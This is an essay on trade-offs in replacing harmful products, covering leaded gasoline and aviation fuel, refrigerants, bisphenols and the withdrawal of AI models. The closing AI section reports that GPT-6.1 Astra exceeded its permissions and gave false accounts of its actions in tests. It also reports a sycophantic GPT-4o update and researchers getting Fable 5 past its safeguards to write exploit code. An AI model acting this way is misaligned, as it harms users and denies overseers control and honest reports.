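During the 1970s, gasoline supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood, according to Schwartz and colleagues. They matched blood samples from a large national survey with records of how much lead refiners used. Blood lead rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less. The link remained after they allowed for income, diet and other sources of lead. Researchers got similar results in experiments where they added lead with an unusual mix of isotopes to gasoline and traced it in people's blood.

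They predicted that in 1986 alone the new limit would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors then recommended follow-up, and 1.7 million below 15 micrograms. Health agencies now act at 3.5, so the first figure greatly understates the number of children who benefited. Between the late 1970s and 1988–1991, average blood lead in the United States fell by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms. Food companies stopped soldering cans with lead over the same period, so the reduction of lead in gasoline does not account for all of the fall.

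A rough calculation shows how the harm from benzene compares with the harm from lead. The World Health Organization estimates that breathing 1 microgram of benzene per cubic metre for a lifetime causes 6 extra cases of leukaemia per million people. If the change of fuel had raised the average level by that amount for all 240 million Americans, it would have caused about 1,440 cases over a 70-year lifetime, or about 20 a year. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that the lead limit would prevent 5,160 deaths in 1986, counting only white men aged 40 to 59. Their estimate relied on blood-pressure studies that were new at the time, but later research has strengthened the link between lead and heart disease. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the lead limit would have prevented far more deaths than this increase in benzene would have caused.

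MTBE is harder to compare, because most of its cost was for cleaning up water. In 2005, estimates of the national cleanup cost ranged from the oil industry's figure of about $1.5 billion to the water utilities' figure of $25 billion or more. The higher figure is about $13 billion in 1983 dollars, which is less than two years of the lead rule's estimated net benefits if blood-pressure effects are included, or about ten years if they are not. But the costs fell heavily on towns such as Santa Monica, while the whole country benefited from removing lead. Better tanks could have prevented many of the leaks without bringing back lead.

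### Did older engines suffer valve damage?

An exhaust valve closes against a metal ring in the cylinder head, called the valve seat. In many engines built before about 1971, the seat was soft iron. Lead compounds from the fuel formed a thin layer between the valve and seat that kept them from sticking. Without that layer, the hot valve can weld to tiny spots on the seat and tear them away each time it opens. The valve gradually sinks into the head until it no longer closes properly, and the engine loses power.

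Laboratory and track tests confirmed that this "valve-seat recession" could happen, but mostly at sustained high speeds and under heavy loads. Studies of vehicles in ordinary use generally found no unusual wear. In the mid-1970s the US Army switched trucks, construction machines, motorcycles and generators to unleaded fuel and detected no increase in valve problems. The Postal Service switched its heavy trucks in 1980, and its maintenance records showed no abnormal wear either.

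The EPA's limit of 0.10 grams of lead per gallon still left a small margin for engines designed for leaded gasoline. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a fact sheet from the congressional audit office, the EPA had concluded from three vehicle studies that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon. The EPA also stopped refineries from trading lead rights once the limit took effect, because a driver who always bought from a refinery that had sold its rights might get too little lead.

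Farmers were the most worried, since tractors work hard for hours at a time. In 1987, tests ordered by Congress found that soft valve seats in some farm engines wore quickly on unleaded fuel at high speed and heavy load. Owners could fit hardened seats at the next engine rebuild or add sodium or potassium compounds to the fuel. When Britain ended general sales of leaded gasoline at the start of 2000, filling stations sold a replacement with such an additive, but demand soon fell too low to justify a separate pump. The problem was limited to a small group of engines and did not arise in ordinary driving. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

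### Why aviation gasoline is still leaded

About 175,000 piston aircraft are in active use in the United States, and they burned an estimated 180 million gallons of leaded gasoline in 2023, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). The standard fuel, 100LL ("100 octane, low lead"), can contain about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, some 20 times the 1986 limit for car gasoline. At that concentration, 180 million gallons would contain about 380 tonnes of lead.

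Aircraft engines are prone to knock because they have large, air-cooled cylinders and run at high power for long periods. A driver who hears knocking can slow down, but severe knock can destroy an aircraft engine during a climb. The 100 in 100LL is close to a motor octane rating, and premium car gasoline has a motor octane rating of only about 88. Some low-performance aircraft can safely use ethanol-free car gasoline or a 94-octane unleaded aviation fuel, but others need 100-octane fuel.

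Aircraft are also replaced more slowly than cars without catalytic converters were, since many fly for 50 years or more. Each model is legally approved for particular fuels, so a new fuel needs approval for thousands of combinations of engine and airframe. The market for aviation gasoline is also tiny, equal to about 0.2% of the 100 billion gallons of car gasoline that Americans bought each year in the mid-1980s, so fuel companies have less to gain from solving the problem.

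Regulators did not force the change in aviation fuel either. Aircraft have no catalytic converters for lead to ruin, and the EPA did not formally find that lead from aircraft endangers health until 2023. That finding requires the FAA to set standards for the fuel. The supply of tetraethyllead may end before regulation forces a change, because only one company sells it to the American market, and that company has indicated that it will eventually stop production.

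### What went wrong in the trials

For years pilots hoped for a "drop-in" fuel, one that could replace 100LL with no paperwork or changes to the aircraft. Before 2014, an industry research programme examined 279 experimental fuels and tested nearly 80 unleaded blends in engines without finding one. The FAA has concluded that a drop-in fuel is not feasible. Part of the difficulty is that the specification for 100LL includes lead, so no unleaded fuel can fully meet it. The FAA's test programme also found no unleaded fuel that met the other requirements and suited every engine.

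One candidate fuel, from the oil company Phillips 66, contained a manganese additive. It failed the third phase of the FAA's tests, which found "deposits and significant signs of preignition", according to General Aviation News (2024). Preignition means that a hot spot lights the fuel before the spark does. Phillips 66 then paused its testing.

In June 2023 the University of North Dakota, which runs a large flight school, switched its training aircraft to a lower-octane unleaded fuel, rated at 94 octane. By October it had gone back to leaded 100LL because mechanics had found exhaust valves sinking into their seats. Lycoming, which made the engines, blamed the fuel's low aromatic content combined with certain operating conditions. Other flight schools had used the fuel for years without reporting the same damage, so the lack of lead alone does not explain it.

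G100UL, from the small company General Aviation Modifications Inc. (GAMI), got further. In 2022 the FAA approved it for every spark-ignition aeroplane engine and airframe. A fuel supplier made more than a million gallons, yet by summer 2026 only four airports sold it. Some aircraft owners in California reported peeling paint and leaking fuel tanks, which GAMI attributed to old or poorly applied materials. The aircraft maker Cirrus warned in June 2024 that using G100UL might void warranties, according to a headline in the *In the Press* list kept by EAGLE, the government and industry programme to end leaded aviation fuel.

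GAMI's route to approval gave distributors less reassurance than the FAA's alternative, fleet authorization. GAMI obtained a supplemental type certificate, which shows that the fuel meets safety rules in the listed aircraft. That process does not check whether the fuel damages pumps, hoses and storage tanks, and the company keeps its test data private. Fleet authorization takes longer, but it includes tests of the supply system and requires a specification that the wider industry has reviewed. Fuel sellers and engine makers can also examine the evidence themselves.

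### Approvals and the 2030 target

Three fuels are still candidates:

| Fuel | Approval | Industry specification | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL (GAMI) | All spark-ignition aeroplanes since 2022; not yet helicopters | GAMI is seeking one | Effects on paint and sealants; acceptance by manufacturers |
| 100R (Swift Fuels) | More than 1,200 engine and 1,600 airframe models | For production, since September 2025 | High-performance engines |
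| UL100E (LyondellBasell and VP Racing) | None yet | For testing only, since late 2025 | Results of the FAA's tests |

Swift Fuels (2026) announced the long list for 100R in July and claimed that the aircraft on it use up to 56% of all 100LL. The FAA notes that the list covers the same aircraft that already had approval for 94-octane fuel, so it does not yet help the engines that need more octane. The 56% may also be too high, because the company gave almost the same figure, 55%, for the share of aircraft covered in AVweb's *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center*, and high-performance aircraft usually burn more fuel than the others. Swift plans to test seven high-performance engines and expects the remaining approvals by early 2028. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe* that European regulators extended the American approvals for 100R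 to more aircraft in October 2026.

UL100E contains ethers, the chemical family that includes MTBE, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*. A leak from an airport tank could therefore raise some of the same groundwater concerns, though on a much smaller scale than car gasoline did. The FAA plans to compare the toxicity, exhaust emissions and performance of all three fuels.

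Congress has told the FAA to help end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, where many communities depend on small aircraft. Until then, airports generally have to keep selling leaded 100LL unless a suitable replacement becomes available sooner. The rule protects pilots whose aircraft cannot use another fuel, since the wrong fuel can cause a high-performance engine to fail. But many small airports have only one tank for aviation gasoline, so they need a second tank or a truck before they can also offer unleaded fuel.

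The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* reports that only 212 airports had any unleaded aviation fuel in summer 2026. Few sold G100UL or 100R, so most must have been selling lower-octane types. Every aircraft will need at least a new label, a handbook supplement and a logbook entry. Some may need different pistons, new ignition timing, a system that injects fluid to prevent knock, or even a different engine. The FAA does not yet know what those changes will cost.

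Each of the three fuels can mix safely with 100LL in an aircraft's tanks, but the FAA has not established whether they can mix with one another. If they cannot, a pilot who fills up with one fuel may be unable to top up with another at the next airport, and the industry will have to settle on one fuel or build separate tanks for each. The FAA expects to authorize 100R and UL100E for wide use in 2027 and to publish a full schedule late that year, which leaves about three years to convert the whole country outside Alaska. The agency's outgoing deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, suggested in July that the work could run past 2030. A delay looks likely because neither the cost of modifications nor the choice of fuel is settled.

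## When is an imperfect substitute better than waiting for a clean one?

An imperfect substitute is better than waiting when it does much less harm than the thing it replaces and no clean alternative is close to ready. HFC-134a met both conditions as a replacement for CFC-12 in the early 1990s. Another ten years of CFC-12 would have been worse for the ozone layer and for the climate. Replacing HCFC-22 with R-410A was a closer decision, because it protected the ozone layer but added to warming. The main danger of a stopgap is that people keep using it after something better becomes available, as happened with HFCs in many countries.

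### Comparing one risk with another

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener proposed a method called risk tradeoff analysis. A rule aims to reduce a "target risk", but it may create "countervailing risks", and regulators should count both. Esty (1996), in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, explains its four types of countervailing risk:

| Type | Countervailing risk | Example |
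|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same harm, same people | HCFCs still destroy some ozone |
| Substitution | Different harm, same people | HFCs spare ozone but warm the climate |
| Transfer | Same harm, other people | A town blocks an incinerator, which goes to a less influential town |
| Transformation | Different harm, other people | MTBE pollutes wells near leaking fuel tanks |

Graham and Wiener thought regulators often overlook these risks because they fall outside the regulators' mandate. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, members measured substances by their ozone depletion potential, so a country could replace CFCs with any amount of HFCs and still meet its targets.

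Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, recommended choosing the option with the largest value of

reduction in target risk − increase in countervailing risk

He rejected "do no harm" as a test. Suppose one option removes 10 units of risk and adds none, while another removes 100 and adds 15. "Do no harm" favours the first option, although the second reduces total risk by 75 units more. A rule that only requires more good than harm is too weak, because it would also allow an option that removes 100 units and adds 90.

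Wiener's main examples come from medicine. In Britain in the mid-1800s, infections caught in hospital killed 25 to 60% of civilians who had a limb amputated. Surgeons still operated, because patients with gangrene could not wait for a safer method. In the 1860s Joseph Lister introduced antiseptics, and the death rate from infection after amputation at one hospital fell from 45% to 15%. Wiener calls such an improvement "risk-superior", meaning that it reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk.

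Many environmentalists distrusted this kind of analysis. Esty reports that they saw it as a way to tie up regulators in paperwork, and worried that it would neglect harms that are hard to price or that fall on poorer communities. He replies that these are faults of particular procedures, and that regulators who refuse to compare risks still make the trade-offs without noticing them. But the original harm continues while the analysis is being done. Wiener accepts this and suggests a less thorough comparison when a decision is urgent.

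### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in some plastics and can linings. It was also the usual "developer" in thermal paper, the chemical that darkens the dye in a till receipt when heated. BPA can act like the hormone estrogen, and in 2016 the European Union decided to restrict it in thermal paper from January 2020, mainly to protect cashiers.

Most makers of thermal paper replaced bisphenol A (BPA) with a close chemical relative, bisphenol S (BPS). According to ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020), sales of BPA-based paper in the EU fell from 237,000 tonnes in 2018 to 136,000 in 2019. Sales of BPS-based paper rose from 104,000 tonnes to 187,000, an increase equal to about four-fifths of the fall in BPA-based paper.

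BPS has the same pair of phenol rings as BPA, so chemists had reason to expect similar effects. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another relative, bisphenol F. In laboratory tests that compared the chemicals directly, BPS averaged 0.32 times BPA's estrogenic potency, with results ranging from 0.01 to 0.90, and bisphenol F averaged 1.07 times. In zebrafish, BPS reduced the number of eggs and changed hormone levels.

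Lower potency does not necessarily make BPS safer, because more of it may reach the bloodstream in active form. In piglets, 57% of swallowed BPS did so, compared with 0.5% of BPA, according to the review *Are BPA Substitutes as Obesogenic as BPA?*. This difference matters more for food packaging than for receipts, since cashiers absorb the chemical mostly through their skin. A 2026 review, *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology*, concluded that the evidence does not support treating all BPA substitutes as safer, or all of them as more hazardous. Nobody has shown that BPS is worse than BPA for people, but switching to it brought little assurance of safety for its cost.

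Paper makers also had other choices. Developers other than BPA and BPS already made up 31% of the EU market in 2018. Switzerland banned both bisphenols in thermal paper from 2020, and by 2021 the most common developer there was Pergafast 201, which is not a bisphenol. But BPS was still in 19% of Swiss samples.

Germany now plans to propose EU limits on BPA, BPS, bisphenol F and other bisphenols as a group, according to Leatherbiz's *Germany to resubmit bisphenols restriction dossier in 2027* (2026). A group restriction stops companies from replacing a banned chemical with a close relative. It can also rule out a relative that is much less harmful, which is why the Protocol's technical panel objects to treating all PFAS alike.

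### What to count

If a clean alternative is some years away, users can keep the old product until it arrives or adopt a stopgap now and switch again later. Suppose that the clean alternative does no harm and that every harm and cost is in the same unit. Then

gain from the stopgap = W × (H_old − H_stopgap) − E × H_stopgap − S

W is the number of years users would otherwise wait, and H_old and H_stopgap are the yearly harms of the old product and the stopgap. E is the number of extra years people keep using the stopgap because companies have invested in it, and S is the cost of switching a second time.

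For CFC-12 and HFC-134a, people knew some of these terms fairly well around 1990:

| Term | What people could know around 1990 |
|---|---|
| Harm from CFC-12 | Scientists had measured the ozone loss, though not its full effects |
| Harm from a kilogram of HFC-134a | The IPCC's 1990 report gave it a GWP of 1,200, compared with 7,300 for CFC-12 |
| Future HFC use | Hard to predict; growth in developing countries later far exceeded early scenarios |
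| Arrival of a clean alternative | Unknown, and different for each use |
| Cost of a second switch | Possible to estimate for one factory, but not when it would happen |
| Extra years of use | Hard to put a number on, though producers had already defended CFCs for over a decade |

HFC-134a's warming was therefore no surprise. *25 years Greenfreeze*, a 2018 history by the German development agency GIZ, says HFC-134a was always meant to be an "interim" refrigerant. GIZ has promoted hydrocarbons for decades, so it has a reason to stress this, but the 1990 figures support the claim. The serious errors were in predicting how much HFC people would use and for how long.

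The second switch probably cost little compared with the harm from more CFC-12. Suppose a factory makes 500,000 refrigerators a year, each holding 150 g of refrigerant, and a second conversion costs $5 million. If all the refrigerant eventually escapes, replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a one year earlier avoids the equivalent of about 710,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The second conversion then costs about $7 per tonne avoided, before counting any benefit to the ozone layer. A factory that moves from HCFC-22 to R-410A gets no climate benefit to offset the cost of a second conversion.

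### Ten years of delay

The table shows the effect of waiting by comparing equal amounts of gas, emitted at 100,000 tonnes a year for ten years. It uses the Protocol's values. An ODP-tonne is the amount of a gas that destroys as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11.

| Gas | Ozone damage (ODP-tonnes) | Warming (billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1,000,000 | 10.9 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1.43 |
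| HCFC-22 | 55,000 | 1.81 |
| R-410A | 0 | 2.09 |
| HFC-32 | 0 | 0.68 |

Continuing to use CFC-12 while waiting for a clean substitute causes more ozone loss and more warming than switching to the imperfect one, so there is no need to weigh one harm against the other. This would be true even if ozone loss cancelled half of CFC-12's warming.

Replacing HCFC-22 with R-410A requires a choice between protecting the ozone layer and limiting warming. The switch avoids 55,000 ODP-tonnes but adds the equivalent of 278 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 5,100 tonnes for each ODP-tonne avoided. With the newer, lower estimate of HCFC-22's ozone depletion potential, that figure rises to about 7,300 tonnes. Switching is better than waiting only if an ODP-tonne does more damage than that much carbon dioxide. Scientists can estimate the skin cancers from ozone loss and the warming, but comparing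 them also takes a judgment about values.

A better substitute can remove the need to choose between accepting an imperfect one and waiting. HFC-32 does less harm than HCFC-22 to both the ozone layer and the climate, so in Wiener's terms it is risk-superior. Its mild flammability is a new risk, but installers can reduce it.

### Why lifetime matters

Choosing a substitute means acting on incomplete evidence, so it helps if a mistake fades after people stop making it. The share of a gas that remains t years after its release is

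share left = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is its atmospheric lifetime.

| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Left after 30 years | Time until 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 5.2 | 0.3% | 12 years |
| HCFC-22 | 11.6 | 8% | 27 years |
| HFC-134a | 14 | 12% | 32 years |
| CFC-12 | 102 | 75% | 235 years |
| HFC-23 | 222 | 87% | 511 years |

In the ten-year example, some gas breaks down while emissions continue. When emissions stop, the air holds about 950,000 tonnes of CFC-12 or 715,000 tonnes of HFC-134a. Thirty years later, about 710,000 tonnes of the CFC-12 would remain, but only 84,000 tonnes of the HFC-134a. If a government regretted choosing HFC-134a and stopped emitting it, most of the build-up would be gone within a generation, while most of the CFC-12 built up by waiting would still be in the air.

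In practice the recovery takes longer, because equipment keeps leaking after sales end and the oceans retain some of the heat. Breakdown products can also outlast the gas, as TFA does, so a mistake with HFO-1234yf would be harder to correct than its short lifetime suggests.

### Does a stopgap remove the pressure for a clean answer?

Critics of stopgaps argue that they might delay a clean alternative, because once a tolerable substitute is on sale, customers stop complaining, governments turn to other problems, and producers have new factories and patents to defend. The Open University's *Greenfreeze* notes that some of the companies that called HCFCs and HFCs the only solution in the short to medium term also owned patents on them.

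The formula gives how long that delay would have to be. If the clean alternative was ten years away, for example, it can be used to calculate how many years of HFC-134a would cause as much warming as ten years of CFC-12.

| Yearly use | Using the Protocol's GWPs | If ozone loss cancelled half of CFC-12's warming |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 76 years | 38 years |
| Grows by 5% a year | 36 years | 25 years |

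Waiting for the clean alternative would have taken ten years anyway, so the stopgap has to delay it by a further 15 to 66 years before it does more harm to the climate than waiting. If use is growing, a much shorter delay is enough, because HFC use in the later years is much greater than the CFC use it is compared with.

Governments took 29 years to get from the Montreal Protocol (1987) to the Kigali Amendment (2016), and HFC-134a will remain in use for decades more. On the least favourable assumptions, the stopgap could therefore have caused more warming than a ten-year wait. This comparison assumes that a clean alternative would have been ready for every use by the end of the wait, but car makers had no widely accepted successor to HFC-134a until about 2012, some 20 years after they began using it. The comparison also leaves out at least a million ODP-tonnes of ozone damage.

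The 29 years between 1987 and the Kigali Amendment are only partly an argument against HFCs. HFCs were hardly on the market in 1987, and many uses had no alternative to them for years afterwards. The objection is stronger for the later years, when HFC use kept growing even though, according to the Ozone Secretariat, substitutes existed for many uses.

The years before the Montreal Protocol are harder for the critics to explain. Companies had no good substitute for CFCs in most uses, but this did not push them to find a clean one, and they dropped their research when the threat of regulation faded. Without the prospect of HCFCs and HFCs, governments might also have taken longer to agree to a phase-out, which could well have prolonged CFC use without producing a clean alternative any sooner.

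Deadlines seem to have mattered more than whether a stopgap existed. The Protocol set an end date for HCFCs in developed countries in 1992, and those countries had almost stopped using them by 2020. It did not limit HFCs until 2019, and their use kept growing. But many HCFC users moved to HFCs, so the HCFC deadline did not guarantee a clean successor. A deadline works better if it also limits the harm that the next substitute can do.

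### Skipping HFCs with hydrocarbon refrigerators

Refrigerator makers were among the few large users of CFCs that could skip HFCs early on. In 1992 most West German manufacturers planned to replace CFC-12 with HFC-134a. Greenpeace wanted them to use propane and butane instead, but they refused. DKK Scharfenstein, an East German company later called Foron, agreed to try. It was facing closure after a buyer withdrew, and it had less to change than its rivals. Its insulation had never contained CFCs because of shortages in East Germany, according to Digital Trends' *US fridges are terrible for the environment but that could change*.

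Many in the industry opposed the design, known as Greenfreeze, and Cooling Post notes that they had largely adopted HFC-134a by then. Greenpeace collected 70,000 orders in three weeks, before Foron had built a production model. Mass production began in March 1993. That spring Bosch, Siemens, Liebherr and Miele introduced their own hydrocarbon models, and a new safety standard allowed hydrocarbons in household refrigerators.

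HFC-134a was already available when Greenfreeze reached the market, so the stopgap did not prevent a clean alternative, but it did slow the alternative's spread. According to GIZ, the World Bank decided only in October 1993, after German officials intervened, that money for replacing CFCs could pay for hydrocarbon projects as well as HFC-134a. In 1994 the Multilateral Fund approved its first hydrocarbon project, which converted production lines at the Chinese company Haier with help from Liebherr.

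The United States was much slower to adopt hydrocarbon refrigerators. They had been on sale in Germany for more than 15 years when General Electric announced plans for an isobutane model in early 2010, and the company still needed the EPA's approval. *Powell's Ponderings Enter Hydrocarbons* reported that most American repair technicians had little or no experience with isobutane. Investment in HFC-134a was probably only part of the reason for the delay. Manufacturers also worried about liability, because American refrigerators were larger and many had electric defrost heaters that could ignite a leak.

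By 2018 about two-thirds of the roughly 100 million household refrigerators and freezers made each year used hydrocarbons. GIZ estimates that using hydrocarbons instead of HFC-134a had avoided emissions equivalent to 62 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since the early 1990s. That is about 4% of the world's HFC emissions in 2020 alone. The small refrigerant charge that makes hydrocarbons safe in a household refrigerator also limits the climate benefit. Household refrigeration accounted for only about 2% of world HFC use in 2010.

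GIZ attributes the success partly to timing, because the alternative was ready just as the Montreal Protocol was forcing factories to change. A factory that converted straight from CFC-12 to isobutane paid for one conversion instead of two and avoided patent fees on HFCs.

Air conditioners have been harder to convert to propane because they need larger refrigerant charges and partly because a technician has to connect the indoor and outdoor units. GIZ has supported propane production lines at Gree in China and Godrej & Boyce in India since 2008. By 2018 people in India had bought more than 600,000 propane air conditioners, while the world market was roughly 100 million room units a year. Developing countries have to stop almost all HCFC use by 2030, so manufacturers still using HCFC-22 there cannot wait long for propane to become easier to use. They can convert directly to propane where trained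 installers are available, but HFC-32 is the better stopgap elsewhere.

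## What takes the place of an AI system that is withdrawn or held back?

Users who lose an AI model usually move to another general-purpose model, often from the same company. In the main cases of 2025 and 2026, they got an older version, a newer model with a different manner, or the same model with more functions blocked. Researchers have proposed designs that should be safer from the start, but none was ready to replace these models. The companies made most of the decisions to withdraw or hold back models themselves. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended in June 2026 because of a US government order.

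Withdrawing a model takes away something people already use in their work or private lives. If a company instead holds back a model before release, users keep what they have and miss only an improvement. Companies also retire models for commercial reasons, and the reason they give in public may be incomplete.

| Case | What happened | Main reason | What users had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdrawn within days | Flattering, unsafe behaviour | The previous version |
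| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Withdrawn, then restored for paying users | Simpler product | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Retired from ChatGPT | Low use, and reportedly safety | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspended for 19 days | Government security order | Older Claude models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never released | Failed safety tests | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Sol |

### GPT-4o

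In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but other tests looked good, so OpenAI released the update. Three days after completing the release, it began returning users to the previous version, which still ran well enough to take over within about a day. However, To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the previous version remained sycophantic.

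On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models with GPT-5. A spokesperson said users would no longer have to pick a model for each task, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Consumer accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no notice period, as Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted. After a day of protest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

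In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they do not show how common these feelings were among users. But they help explain why a model with better test scores was not an adequate replacement for everyone. A larger study of the protests, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that users also discussed notice periods and whether the replacements were ready.

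OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI also found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. By then the company faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users. In October 2025, Altman had said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

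Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, while the *Journal* said it could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its own app but kept it in its API, the service developers use to build their own products on its models. People willing to do some technical work could therefore still use it, and some set up personal versions.

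Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer models were colder. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had another language model score the replies out of 10. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

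The replacement was therefore safer in some ways and less safe in others. The result on empathy is weaker than it looks, because scores close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference and a model's scores may not match what people feel. Keeman and Keeman also tested the small GPT-5-mini, but most people who lost GPT-4o in February were paying users with access to larger models.

### Claude Fable 5

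Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

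The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an openly downloadable Chinese model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail.

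Users still had Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It acknowledges that harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before.

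Some users thought the product was weaker when it returned. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmark group, recorded a fall in Fable 5's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified the figures. A drop that large would be surprising if Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked requests, so the test may have counted some of them as failures.

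### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes gave a false account of its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. A more persistent model can do more work unattended, but it may carry on when it should stop and ask.

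Users kept GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month and had related weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. Holding back the new version therefore prevented an increase in risk but did not reduce the risk from Astra.

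The day after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, from a cheaper line of models, and advertised "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and office work at a fifth of Astra's prices. It sold Sol on price and performance, so the release was commercial, although it gave customers something new while they waited.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers got an improved Astra only about two to seven weeks late. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The new Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские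 модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded to the higher ratings with more monitoring and stricter filters.

### The possible substitutes

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Familiar tools and known faults | Newer abilities | Weaker safety training |
| Smaller or cheaper model | Most everyday uses | Performance on the hardest tasks | Low prices encourage heavier use |
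| Same model with functions blocked | Most of its abilities | The blocked functions and some harmless requests | People find ways around the block |
| Rival's model | Similar abilities | Saved work and familiar behaviour | Different, possibly weaker safeguards |
| Openly downloadable model | Access that no company can cut off | Often some ability, and the provider's support | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
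| Narrow tool | One task, sometimes done very well | Flexibility | Misuse within its speciality, or trust outside it |
| Human work | Judgement and responsibility | Speed, low cost and constant availability | Work goes undone, or tired people make mistakes |

An older model is the easiest fallback because the company has already tested it and often still runs it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some older models for organisations that are adapting their work to new ones. But if the company replaced the older model partly for safety reasons, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, returning to it also brings back its safety problems.

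A cheaper model is not necessarily less dangerous. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as the new Astra and has the same "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

The effect of withdrawing a model on total harm depends on what its users switch to. Suppose the withdrawn model causes one unit of harm per user, an older model from the same company half a unit, and a downloadable model without safeguards five units. Total harm falls by half if everyone switches to the older model, but rises if more than one user in nine chooses the downloadable model instead. Most people who use a chatbot for letters or homework have little reason to seek out a model without safeguards, while people who want help with an attack have a strong reason to. The average user's behavior is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous users will respond.

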